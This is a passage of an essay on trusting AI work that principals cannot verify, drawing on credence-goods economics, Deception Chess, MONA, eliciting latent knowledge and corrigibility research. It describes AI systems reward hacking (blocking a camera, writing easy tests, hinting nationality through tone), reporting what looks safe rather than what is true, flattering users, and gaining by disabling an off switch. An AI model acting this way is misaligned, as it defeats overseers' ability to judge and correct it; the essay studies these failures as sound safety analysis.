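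With liability alone, the mechanic can charge the same price for every repair. She then gains nothing by exaggerating the problem, so she does the cheapest repair that works. With verifiability alone, she has to earn the same profit on every repair. Suppose a minor repair costs her £50 and a major one £300. If she charges £100 and £500, she makes £150 more on a major repair and has a reason to recommend one to everyone. If she charges £100 and £350, she makes £50 either way, and customers who see these prices can infer that she has no reason to lie.

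If neither condition holds, the mechanic does the minor repair every time and bills for the major one, and customers expect this. Suppose 40% of cars need the major repair and a working car is worth £450 to its owner. The minor repair fixes only the other 60%, so an owner who doesn't know which repair his car needs values it at £270. He will refuse to pay £300, even though an honest mechanic could fix any car for that price and leave him £150 better off. Mechanics in such a market may get no customers.

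Liability is much weaker in practice than in the model. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a badly repaired car may run for a while before it fails, and may then fail for reasons unrelated to the repair. A patient often cannot prove in court that a treatment left her in pain. With a database, the failure could take years to appear, and the owner may never learn that someone copied her records.

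### What experts do when customers cannot check

Field experiments can measure dishonesty in these markets because the researchers know in advance what the customer needs. For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a test patient to 180 dentists. According to The Journalist's Resource, the patient had a recent X-ray and one superficial cavity, which Swiss guidelines say dentists should recheck after a year rather than fill. Even so, 28% of the dentists recommended unnecessary treatment.

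Some of these dentists may have sincerely disagreed with the guidelines. But Gottschalk and colleagues also found that dentists with shorter waiting times were more likely to propose unnecessary treatment. This could be because some were trying to fill empty appointments, though worse dentists may also have shorter waiting times. The number of dentists nearby made no significant difference, so competition alone does not seem to protect patients.

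Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, ran a similar test with computers. They sent undercover customers to 61 Austrian repair shops with computers that all had the same faulty memory module, according to Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016). Half of the customers said insurance would cover the repair. This raised the cost by 80%, according to the University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers*. The increase came mainly from unnecessary parts and inflated working hours.

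The best evidence on how customers' own knowledge affects their treatment comes from taxi rides in Athens. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers took significantly longer detours with passengers who did not know the best route. Passengers who did not know the local tariffs were about 15 percentage points more likely to get a manipulated bill. A passenger's apparent wealth made no difference.

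It is therefore true that we have always trusted experts, but this trust has serious drawbacks, especially where the customer knows least. Still, 72% of the dentists did not recommend unnecessary treatment to a patient who could hardly have detected it. These experiments are less informative about the shop owner's main worry. The dental study does not measure under-treatment, because its patient needed no treatment.

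### Supports for trust when the expert is an AI system

In the short essay *Supervising unreliable experts*, yondonfu argues that organisations already know how to supervise people who know more than their managers. They use peer review, exercises in which colleagues look for weaknesses in a plan, and meetings to discuss what went wrong. Managers also learn enough from these to ask better questions. yondonfu proposes supervising AI models the same way. This seems sensible for a company that orders software every week, but the shop owner orders one database and employs nobody who could review it.

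Someone who cannot check a piece of work has to rely on outside safeguards, such as second opinions, liability and professional norms. Some of these are stronger for AI systems than for human experts, and others are much weaker.

*Second opinions* become far cheaper. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, exaggerating is riskier for a mechanic when the customer can easily consult another, but every extra diagnosis takes time and money. An AI system can examine a database again for very little money, but its second opinion may not be independent of the first. Gottschalk and colleagues found that dentists' recommendations for the same patient varied strikingly, which is worrying but makes it worthwhile to ask another dentist. Two copies of one AI model are much like the engineer and the colleague who repeats her in Goldman's argument, and even models from different developers share some errors.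 A second opinion therefore gives stronger support than before only if it comes from a sufficiently different system.

*Liability* is mostly weaker for AI systems than for human professionals. A negligent doctor can lose her licence, savings and reputation among colleagues, but an AI system has none of these. Its developer can pay damages, and usually has more money than a mechanic. How much the developer owes depends on its contract and local law. The company that sells a coding tool may also blame the company that trained the model, or the customer who wrote the request.

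On the other hand, the work may become easier to verify. A patient under anaesthetic cannot observe her operation, but an engineer can read the exact code of a database years after the AI system built it. This helps the shop owner in a dispute, but only after something has made her suspicious.

Separating the adviser from the seller is one way to prevent over-treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of keeping doctors and pharmacies apart, so that a doctor earns nothing from the drugs she prescribes. This is easy to arrange with AI systems, because the shop owner can have one company's system build the database and another's inspect it. Knowing what interests a single system serves is harder. It receives no commission, but its developer chose what to reward in training, and users cannot see those choices. After the GPT-4o update, which partly rewarded users' approval, ChatGPT flattered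 people, although nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted that.

The way an AI company charges also affects its incentives. If it charges by the amount of computing, it earns more when its system does unnecessary work. If it charges a flat monthly fee, every additional security check costs it money. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention complaints that American health maintenance organisations, which provide care for a fixed payment, often give cheap treatment to patients who need expensive treatment. It is unclear whether AI companies respond to such incentives, but flat fees would encourage them to do too little work, which is the kind of fault the shop owner cannot see.

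*Shared training and norms* allow people to trust a doctor they have never met. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that the Hippocratic Oath and doctors' own motivation can substitute reasonably well for formal liability, though not in profit-seeking institutions. A medical degree is also informative because people who pass the same examinations tend to have similar abilities in practice. This inference is riskier for an AI system, which may do well in an examination and then fail at something any doctor would find easy. Unlike medical schools, developers can train a model once and give every copy the same norms, but the model may not follow them in practice. Coding agents instructed to follow security best practices still often wrote insecure code.

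### A record of what people could see

Track records seem at first to favour AI systems most. If 36 of a mechanic's 40 repairs succeeded, her success rate is 90%, but with so few repairs her true rate could easily be nine points higher or lower. If an AI system succeeded in 36,000 of 40,000 similar tasks, the uncertainty would be only about 0.3 points. Developers could also publish separate rates for small shops, clinics and schools, while a single engineer has too few customers to do this.

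An AI system's track record comes from one version of it, working with particular tools and instructions. A surgeon's results from five years ago are still some evidence about her because she changes slowly, but a developer can change a model overnight. Earlier experiments found that updates sometimes made models much worse at meeting requirements users had not stated.

A more basic problem, present even in a perfectly stable system, is that people compile its track record from cases where they could see the outcome and then rely on it in cases where they cannot. In Endor Labs' tests, for example, anyone who recorded only whether the newer Claude agent's programs ran would have overestimated how often its code was both working and secure by about 50 percentage points. More observations of the same kind would have made the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

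The visible record had some value, because an older Claude agent had done worse on both measures. Good visible work is some evidence of good hidden work, for both people and AI systems. A builder whose visible joints are neat was probably also careful behind the plaster, since care is partly a habit. This assumption is less safe for a system trained on users' approval, because that training rewards only what users notice.

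Goldman answered that hidden outcomes often become visible later. Some leaks are discovered, and after enough of them the shop owner could eventually tell which system builds insecure databases. By then, however, the developer may have replaced that system several times, so her evidence would be about a version she can no longer buy.

A better solution is to deliberately make hidden outcomes visible. Suppose an AI system has built 100,000 databases and independent engineers thoroughly inspect 100 of them, chosen at random. If they find three insecure databases, the insecure share of all 100,000 is probably between about 1% and 9%. Every owner can use this estimate, though almost none could have afforded the inspection. Researchers can also cheaply use the dentists' test on an AI system by sending it thousands of requests from invented customers whose needs they know.

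Inspecting a sample of the work is much more useful for AI systems than for human experts, because the results of one inspection are relevant to everyone who uses the same version. It still requires engineers who can recognise an insecure database, and owners who have reason to trust them. The engineers also have to choose the sample themselves, work for someone other than the developer, and repeat the inspection when the system changes. Even then, a shop owner whose database was built by an AI learns how often such databases are insecure, but not whether hers is. A 3% rate might be acceptable for a scarf shop but much too high for a clinic.

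## Strategy and research, where no test settles the question

Engineers can inspect a sample of 100 databases because they largely agree on what makes a database insecure. Business plans are much harder to inspect this way. Suppose the shop owner asks an AI system whether to open a second shop, and it gives her a 30-page plan for a site near the railway station.

She can write down some requirements, such as spending at most £60,000 and keeping the first shop open on Saturdays, and a machine could check those. But a foolish plan can meet all of them. She mainly wants a good plan, and she does not know how to turn "good" into something a machine could check.

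As with the order of scarves, a critic could find mistakes in the plan without showing whether she should follow it. Correcting an outdated rent might cut the expected profit from £20,000 a year to £14,000, which could still be worth having. Someone also has to weigh objections such as a rival across the street, which may take some of her customers but also bring more shoppers to the area. Two experienced retailers could agree on every fact in the plan and still disagree about whether to follow it. The same is true of policy analyses and research proposals.

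### Advice from stronger chess players

A shop owner who gets bad advice about a second shop may also have to wait a year to find out. A chess game ends within hours, but a weak player still cannot easily tell which of a strong player's suggestions are good.

In *Deception Chess*, Zane (2023) describes an experiment that imitates people taking advice from AI systems that know more than they do. A weak chess player faced a stronger opponent with the help of three advisers, who were better than both players. One adviser wanted the weak player to win and the other two wanted the player to lose, but the player did not know which adviser was trying to help. The advisers argued for their suggestions in a text chat.

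In the first game, a player called Alex beat a computer program. By Zane's rough estimates, the program's rating was about 400 points higher than Alex's, so Alex could have expected to win about one game in 11 without help.

This is encouraging, but Alex had not worked out whom to trust. At the end, Alex thought it 70% likely that aphyer, one of the two dishonest advisers, was the honest one. Earlier, when Zane, the real honest adviser, recommended an aggressive queen move, aphyer warned that it was probably a plot to trap the queen. Alex followed aphyer, whose alternative turned out to be better. The dishonest advisers had given mostly good advice in the first half of the game to gain trust, and Zane thinks this was a major reason they failed.

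Some bad chess moves have a witness of error that an adviser can point to, such as a reply that captures the queen. Other moves are bad only because they weaken the player's position, which takes skill to see. One dishonest adviser kept recommending a quiet king move that everyone else thought was bad. He later explained that he could hardly back down, because nobody had a concrete refutation and an honest adviser would not give in to people who might be lying. At about the same stage, Zane recommended a sacrifice that would have led to a simpler, winning position, but the others were suspicious and Alex rejected it. Alex had no short, decisive evidence about either move.

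The second game went worse. The player, Max, was new to chess, so the advisers were further above his level. They could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with him and relied on general principles, which a dishonest adviser can cite as easily as an honest one. Eventually a dishonest adviser told Max to capture a rook. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder, and the opponent could indeed respond by taking Max's queen. Max was worried about running out of time and captured the rook immediately. He lost, and said afterwards that he was sure this adviser had been lying.

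Time pressure therefore explains part of Max's defeat, and he was also confused about chess notation. One win and one loss are too few to show how often a weak player can find the honest adviser, and Zane never organised a third game. The players could also often see within a few moves how earlier advice had turned out, an advantage the shop owner lacks.

### Research with and without a score

Some research does come with a test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) contrast projects that an automatic score can settle with projects that people have to judge. In one scored project, AI agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline. In another, they looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a setup that imitates people supervising AI systems more capable than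 themselves. The agents' attempts were scored by testing the trained model, and they reportedly did better than human researchers in a limited comparison.

Someone who cannot follow the agents' methods can still read the score. But the score does not show whether a weak model is a good stand-in for a human supervisor, so someone still has to judge whether the project answers the question people care about. An automatic score is also little help to researchers in choosing which hypotheses to test, deciding what evidence would settle a question or recognising when an approach has failed.

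To test how well agents handle such work, Kirgis and colleagues used two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models can take on and how to control them. The other looked for a way to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data. The researchers gave each paper's research question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for its use of the model, plus computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it had been submitted to the conference.

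Both authors rejected the agents' work. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got 2 and the one on tables got 1. The agents had done all the programming and run hundreds of experiments, but they had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned the most ambitious ideas early. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

The reviewers did not need a complete specification of good research to find these faults. The agent working on tables had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". He could object without finding a signal that works, because a few failures do not prove that success is impossible.

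The reviewers could also recognise what was useful. They were impressed by the agents' surveys of earlier research and found a few minor results interesting. For example, training a model on harmful answers to a narrow range of questions can make it misbehave much more widely, but the personas agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

### How far this shows that experts can judge research

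These reviewers were about as well prepared as anyone could be, because they had spent months on the questions they gave the agents. People usually delegate a question to avoid that work. A researcher new to the question would probably have found the answer harder to judge. If AI systems start to answer questions that no person has made progress on, nobody will have this kind of preparation.

Both papers were also clearly bad, so the experiment doesn't show how often the reviewers would reject good work, especially work that took a different approach from their own, or approve an impressive paper with one well-hidden fault. The reviewers knew an AI agent had written the papers, which may have made them harsher.

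The same problem affects the AI reviewers that the agents consulted. Each agent could ask a separate copy of the model to review its draft. These reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. But a reviewer that rejects every paper would also have rejected these drafts, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model was doing that. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

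Ordinary reviewers, who have not spent months on the same question, are much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and repeating the process would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers. Both figures would hold if, for example, each committee accepted 250 of 1,000 papers, with only 125 in common. Each would then accept 125 papers that the other rejected, making 250 disagreements. Two committees that picked at random would have about 63 accepted papers in common, so the reviewers do better than chance, but acceptance by one committee is still weak evidence that another would accept the same paper.

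Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and they disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly. A repeat of the tables project using another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar faults. The team plans further experiments with stronger models, whose mistakes may be less obvious.

### Approving a plan that nobody understands

Paul Christiano gives the example of an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or reject it because they do not understand it. If they always reject such proposals, they permanently give up many things that AI systems could do for them.

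Suppose an AI system recommends business plans to a shop owner who cannot judge them. Each sound plan would earn her £20,000, each unsound one would lose her £60,000, and 70% are sound. If she approves every plan, she loses an average of £4,000 per plan, because 0.7 × £20,000 is £14,000 and 0.3 × £60,000 is £18,000. So she should reject them all. Although this avoids every bad plan, a retailer who could pick out the sound ones would earn an average of £14,000 for each plan she looked at, so being unable to judge them costs the shop owner that much per plan.

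She would do better to approve every plan if more than 75% of them were sound. But to know that, she would need a reliable record of how often the system's plans are sound, which is hard to compile if experts disagree about what makes a plan sound.

Competition can make it riskier to reject a plan she does not understand. If her rivals follow such plans and most of the plans succeed, she may lose customers to them. Christiano makes a similar point about AI development. He thinks people who take things slowly will lose out to others who do not.

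Some plans that look wrong to experts are excellent. In 2016 AlphaGo, an AI program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder and later understood was brilliant. AlphaGo could learn such moves safely because the rules of Go determine exactly who has won. No such rules determine whether a business plan is good. If an AI system learned to maximise the profits in a shop's accounts, a plan that nobody understood might be brilliant, or it might raise the reported profits by hiding a debt.

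### Rewarding steps instead of outcomes

One response is to train AI systems so that they have no incentive to learn plans that people do not understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a method for this in *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"). They want to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want, at least two of which are needed to get the reward.

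In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the steps that lead to the highest total reward over the whole task. It may therefore learn to take a first step that earns nothing but makes a trick possible later. With MONA, the agent learns to maximise only the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval of the current step. The overseer, a person or a system acting for one, bases this approval on how useful she expects the step to be for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next. If she sees no point in a step, the agent gets little reward for it, even if it would have led to a very high reward later.

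One experiment used a game on a four-by-four board. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points for each step. The game ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then put both in the hole. If the direct route takes ten steps, it earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 points. If the trick takes 30 steps, it earns 2 − 0.30 = 1.70 points, so ordinary training favours the trick.

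*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the experiment's public data. After ordinary training, the agent used the trick 91.5% of the time and did what its designers intended only 7.7% of the time. After training with MONA, it never used the trick and did what they intended 99.9% of the time. Blocking the camera earns no immediate points, and the overseer's approval favoured steps that helped get one box into the hole.

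The overseer in this version was perfect, because the researchers calculated its approval from a plan they already knew to be good. The experiment shows that the method removes the incentive for the trick, but not that a person could give such good approval in a complicated task. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn from examples. In the best run, the agent still never used the trick, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. The pilot ran for at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has barely learned to push boxes is unlikely to discover the trick, so the result is weak evidence that MONA is safe with an imperfect overseer.

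Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues is closer to the work people give AI systems. A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned a reward if the program passed those tests. The overseer, another language model, judged whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were too easy and programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The overseer did not have to notice when tests were too easy, because the model gained nothing by writing tests that were easier to pass.

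### What the overseer still has to judge

With MONA, the overseer has to understand only a single step instead of a whole strategy, but she can still misjudge that step. If a shop owner wrongly thinks a ten-year lease is a good idea, training on her approval will reward an AI system for recommending one. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot prevent these single-step failures, which include flattery. They advise designers to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. This may be easy in a board game, but a business decision such as signing a lease cannot always be divided into smaller steps that make sense separately.

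If the overseer waits to see how a step turns out before approving it, she brings back the incentive that MONA is supposed to remove. In a third experiment, a model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, and then decide from the summary whether to grant the loan. When the researchers based their approval of each summary on the decision it led to, the model learned to hint at the nationality through a more positive or negative tone. The overseer therefore has to judge in advance whether a step seems sensible, which depends more on her own competence.

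She could ask a team of experts to judge the steps for her. The AI system could then learn plans that the experts understand and she does not, but she would have to trust the experts.

The method also has a drawback that better judgement would reduce but probably not remove. An AI system trained this way will not learn plans that the overseer cannot understand, whether they are harmful or excellent. AlphaGo's famous move would have been difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because human experts did not see its value in advance. MONA thus largely settles Christiano's dilemma by giving up the plans that nobody understands.

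The system can still go beyond what the overseer could do herself, because she may recognise a good step that she would never have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if her approval correctly predicts how well an expert would do after each possible step, the trained system will do at least as well as that expert. This is because the system always picks the best step, counting both the immediate reward and how well the expert would do from there, whereas the expert may sometimes pick a worse one.

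Designers can also compromise by letting the agent learn from the rewards of the next few steps as well as the current one. In the game with the camera, looking further ahead helped the agent when the overseer's approval was inaccurate, but an agent that looked too far ahead learned to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues think better monitoring is enough for current AI systems, so they do not recommend MONA for them. They suggest it may become necessary for systems whose failures people cannot detect.

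The overseer could approve more good plans if the agent explained each step to her first. The shop owner might see the value of a site near the station once the AI system told her how many commuters pass it every day. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that such explanations can make single-step reward hacking more likely, because a false but persuasive explanation would also win her approval.

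## Whether narrow targets face the same problem as ambitious ones

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a situation in which the owner of a diamond could not tell whether an AI system had kept it safe. Keeping a diamond safe is about as narrow a target as a person can have, so the thought experiment is a good test of the objection's conclusion that narrow targets lose their advantage over ambitious ones when AI systems do work that people cannot judge.

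### A diamond that looks safe

The diamond is in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that can stop very sophisticated thieves. Nobody knows how to operate all the machinery, so an AI system does it. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences are far too complicated for people to follow, and one of those might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would still show a diamond on its pedestal, and the owner would approve.

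The owner knows exactly what she wants, and the diamond is either there or not. She could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on this because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools every camera. They also think it would be dangerous to depend on a machine that keeps searching for such plans.

They would prefer to ask the AI system itself. If it can predict what a tampered camera will show, it must in some sense have worked out that the camera was tampered with. So they imagine training an extra part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People can train the reporter only on cases simple enough for them to know the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those. One is an honest reporter, which translates what the system knows into terms people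 understand. The other is a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and answers with that. In a case too complicated for people, the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe whenever it looks safe.

If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues had found no method that reliably rules out a human simulator, though they do not claim that training would produce one. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center, which also published the thought experiment, describes a later approach. Roughly, the hope is to explain why the camera normally shows a diamond, and to raise an alarm when it shows one for some other reason. The article is an informal account of research in progress.

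The SmartVault is harder to check than the shop owner's database, because nobody can check it the way the security engineer could check the database by reading the code. The example shows that an aim can be narrow, clear and factual even though nobody can check whether the system achieved it, but not that this is typical of narrow aims.

### A database and an oil fund

For comparison, suppose a country asks an AI system how much of its oil income to save for people alive in 2150. The country wants the policy its citizens would endorse in the long run, which is an ambitious target.

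| | The shop's database | The country's oil fund |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a fact about whether the system met the aim? | Yes, once it is clear what "secure" means | For some parts, such as people's incomes in 2150, but perhaps not for fairness |
| Could anyone judge it now? | A security engineer could, with some errors | Experts could judge parts of it, but nobody could judge the whole |
| Will later events show it? | Sometimes, if there is a leak and someone notices | Only partly, and long after the people who chose the policy have died |
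| Can the principal state it? | Roughly, by relying on what engineers mean by "secure" | Citizens disagree about what is fair, and no expert can settle it for them |
| Can someone undo an error? | She can close the hole but cannot get copied addresses back | Later governments can save more but cannot recover money already spent |

Many questions about the oil fund are factual. If the country saves $1 billion in 2026 and earns 3% a year after inflation, the fund will be worth about $39 billion in 2150. At 2%, it will be worth about $12 billion. An economist can check this arithmetic today, and the people of 2150 will know which rate was closer. But they may still disagree about whether it was fair to ask poor people in 2026 to give up that money for descendants who would probably be richer. There may be a correct answer, but Christiano doubted that people have a single notion of what they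 want in such cases.

Scale is part of the reason nobody can judge the whole, since no one is an expert in oil prices, demography and justice at once. The problem gets worse as the target becomes more ambitious. In his essay on Arbital, Christiano describes an AI system that, if humanity disappeared, could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want, with nobody left to judge whether it had succeeded.

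Time helps less than one might expect in judging the oil fund policy. If the people of 2150 say they are pleased with it, they will have grown up with its results, and perhaps with schools and newspapers that praised it, so they might have been just as pleased with a different policy. Christiano and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by asking the people in one possible future to judge another, so that an AI system would gain nothing by making people easy to please. This seems a good idea, but these people do not exist yet, so someone has to trust the system's predictions of what they would say.

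The database also has the advantage of being familiar. *What is narrow value learning?* describes narrow methods as producing the behaviour people want in one domain, behaviour that isn't expected to carry over to new circumstances. The shop owner can use standards that engineers have developed over decades of building databases, whereas no profession has comparable experience of working out what people owe to the twenty-second century.

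The last row is different because mistakes with the oil fund may be easier to correct than mistakes with the database. A government that learns it has saved too little can save more next year, at least while the oil lasts, but the shop owner cannot undo a leak of her customers' addresses. Holtman (2019) makes a general point about highly capable AI agents: even if an agent lets people fix a flaw in its goals once they discover it, the flaw may kill them before they can do so. The harm an error can do before anyone finds it does not depend on whether the system's aim was narrow. "Delete the records we no longer need" is a narrow request, but a mistake in carrying it out could be permanent.

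### The same problem or a milder one

The best argument that narrow and ambitious targets face the same problem is that people who cannot see whether an AI system's work is good will end up rewarding it for work that looks good. This is equally true whether the work involves a diamond, a database or a savings policy. A voter who reads a fluent report on the year 2150 is in much the same position as the diamond's owner watching her video. Christiano and colleagues think the two cases are similar enough that a method for getting honest answers about the diamond might do much to make very powerful AI systems safe.

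But the problem may still be milder for narrow targets, because they usually come with a standard that some expert or test can apply. Such a standard helps even a principal who cannot apply it herself. Researchers could plant a fault in the billing program and count how many people missed it because everyone agrees that a refund reduces a debt. Engineers can inspect 100 databases at random and publish the share that are insecure. Sandwiching experiments compare laypeople's verdicts with those of experts. All of these methods need some cases where the answer is known.

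Researchers could plant an error in the oil fund's compounding and see who noticed, but they couldn't plant a subtle unfairness to people in 2150 without first knowing what fairness to those people requires. So researchers can measure how often people wrongly approve databases and try to reduce that rate, but nobody can do the same for the ambitious part of the savings policy.

I think this is the most important difference between the two targets. It lets other people find out how much the shop owner should worry, though it doesn't help her judge her own database.

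The advantage of narrow targets shrinks, however, as AI systems outgrow the best experts and not just their own users. Experts are useful only while they can follow the work, and in the SmartVault nobody can. Engineers could still plant the kinds of fault they know about, but they would learn nothing about faults that no person has thought of. Some narrow wishes, such as the shop owner's wish for a good plan for a second shop, also lack an agreed standard today.

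### Wishes that are easy to measure

Having a reliable check on some goals can be bad for the goals that lack one. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano imagines trying to persuade a man called Bob to vote for Alice. A campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But trial and error is not enough to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded.

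Goals that people can measure within a short time are already easier to pursue than other goals. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen this gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever scores best. If a police force uses an AI system to reduce reported crime, the system might find that discouraging reports works better than preventing crimes. A company's system for increasing profit might find that manipulating customers works better than serving them.

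People will notice some of these failures and improve the measures. Christiano expects this to work for a while, until the systems become too complicated for people to correct without more AI systems, which would also pursue something measurable. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong. They really would be getting richer for some time, and the systems would also be good at making them look prosperous. A country that slowed down would fall behind the others.

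The software company that aimed to double its engineers' merged changes is a small example. It reached the goal, while the share of changes that a person reviewed fell. The company may have been happy with this trade-off, but it had set a numerical goal for output and none for how well anyone understood the code.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether this future is likely enough to be worth worrying about, without claiming that its objections are decisive. One reason for doubt is that people do sometimes abandon a measure when it misleads them. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days despite good ratings from users, although flattery is easy to see. Christiano's story is a forecast without numbers, so it gives a plausible direction but little idea of how far things would go.

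If he is right about the direction, being narrow will help with some wishes more than others. A shop owner who wants more visitors to her website can count them every morning, and AI systems will probably get very good at providing them. Her wish for customers' data to stay private is just as narrow, but she can't check whether it is being met by counting something.

### Keeping to work that people can follow

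People could avoid the problem by refusing to use AI systems whose plans they do not understand. Christiano and colleagues consider this option for the SmartVault, but they worry that if incomprehensible plans turn out to be very effective, someone will use them despite the risk.

Technical work shows the same tradeoff. MONA, for instance, gives up strategies whose value the overseer cannot see in advance. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) argues that systems whose goals concern the state of the world at most one step ahead often accept correction but perform worse, and that supervising how they work makes up for only part of the loss.

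It also matters whose understanding sets the limit. If the shop owner may use only what she understands, she has to keep her records in a notebook. If it is enough that some engineer could follow the code, she can have her database, but she has to trust the engineer. This database would still be much better than one nobody can follow, because an engineer could inspect it whenever someone was willing to pay.

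This limit gives narrow targets no inherent advantage, because a government could also refuse any savings policy that its economists cannot explain. It would then know why the AI system recommended saving 40% of the oil income, but would still have to decide whether that was fair.

Limiting AI to work that people can follow makes the most sense where a mistake would be permanent and nobody gains much by being first. For example, a country planning a nuclear waste repository can wait until its engineers understand the design. Where companies compete, the limit would be hard to maintain without an agreement between them.

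### Leaving hard questions to later

Christiano's own answer is to give AI systems preferences about how people make decisions. In *Corrigibility*, he says he wants them to help him, among other things, find out whether he built the right AI, correct his mistakes, stay informed, make better decisions, clarify his preferences, acquire resources, and keep effective control of those resources. He calls an AI system that helps in these ways *corrigible*, in his broad sense of the word.

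Christiano and colleagues describe how such wishes could replace an ambitious target. They suggest that a person today only has to compare possible versions of herself tomorrow and choose which she would trust to decide next, rather than judge the distant future. If the AI system locked the door and she had dinner in one version, but it left the door open and she missed a meal in another, she would probably choose the first. That version of her then chooses among possible versions of herself a day later, and so on. After many steps, someone much wiser may be able to judge things that she cannot understand now. In practice, the AI system would have to predict most of these choices. In the meantime, it would keep people safe and gather resources for their later use.

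Small mistakes could add up. If each day's choice had a one in 1,000 chance of sending the process permanently wrong, the process would have less than a 3% chance of getting through ten years. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and have no other route to wisdom. Most of these mistakes are also reversible, so that rate is far too pessimistic for ordinary life, though perhaps not when people live alongside very persuasive machines.

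Some decisions can't wait until people are wiser. A country whose oil will run out in 30 years has to decide every year how much of the money to spend. Saving all of it until citizens know what is fair would keep the money available, but would itself be a decision against the people who are poor now. Christiano and colleagues assume that AI systems can meet people's basic needs while leaving the larger questions open. This may hold for a very rich society but not for a poor one.

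*what does success look like* notes that a process is sometimes easier to describe than an end goal, but that one then has to be sure the process will work.

### Means that become ends

Control and resources are mostly means to other things. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that an AI system that treats them as valuable in themselves could go badly wrong. The paper's simplest example is Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health.

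They also give a mathematical example, restated here in terms of the shop. Ordinary months are worth 0 points to the owner. After 100 of them on average, she gets an opportunity to expand. She then has to save for a month, which is worth -1 point, and the next month she can open a new shop, which is worth 20 points. This cycle repeats about every 102 months and brings her 19 points each time, or about 0.19 a month.

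Suppose her AI system has wrongly learned that a month of saving is worth 1 point, perhaps because it has seen her choose to save. It then calculates that opening the shop earns 21 points every 102 months, or about 0.21 a month, while saving forever earns 1 point a month. So it keeps saving and never opens the shop. She loses 1 point every month, the worst possible result in this example.

Marklund and colleagues show that a common way of learning from people's choices can mistake things people expect to be useful for things they want in themselves. Their proof that slight confusion between the two leads to severe failure covers only a simple example. They expect the confusion to matter most where the real goal is hard to reach often and the means to it are easy to keep. Money and power seem to fit this fairly well. So an AI system that serves people's wishes about control also needs to know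 what the control is for, which brings back some of the questions Christiano hoped to postpone.

### Whether people can tell that they are in control

Even if control is the right target, a principal has to know whether she has it. She needs a system that stops or changes course when she tells it to, and she needs to know when to give those instructions.

Researchers have made some progress on obedience. Suppose a system earns 10 points for finishing a job and nothing if someone stops it, and there is a 50% chance that someone will. Its expected score is 5 if it leaves its off switch alone. If it can disable the switch but loses 1 point by doing so, its expected score rises to 9, which gives it an incentive to disable the switch. The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* removes this incentive by scoring each action according to how well it would have served the original goal if the system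 had rejected any attempt to change or stop it. Leaving the switch alone then scores 10, and disabling it scores 9. The method produced the intended behaviour in simple simulated worlds and in language models given the new goal as a written instruction.

The shop owner could have a system that obeys her perfectly and still never stop it from building an insecure database, because the page looks fine to her. She can stop the system at any time, but she does not know when she should. Control over the result therefore still depends on the judgement she lacks.

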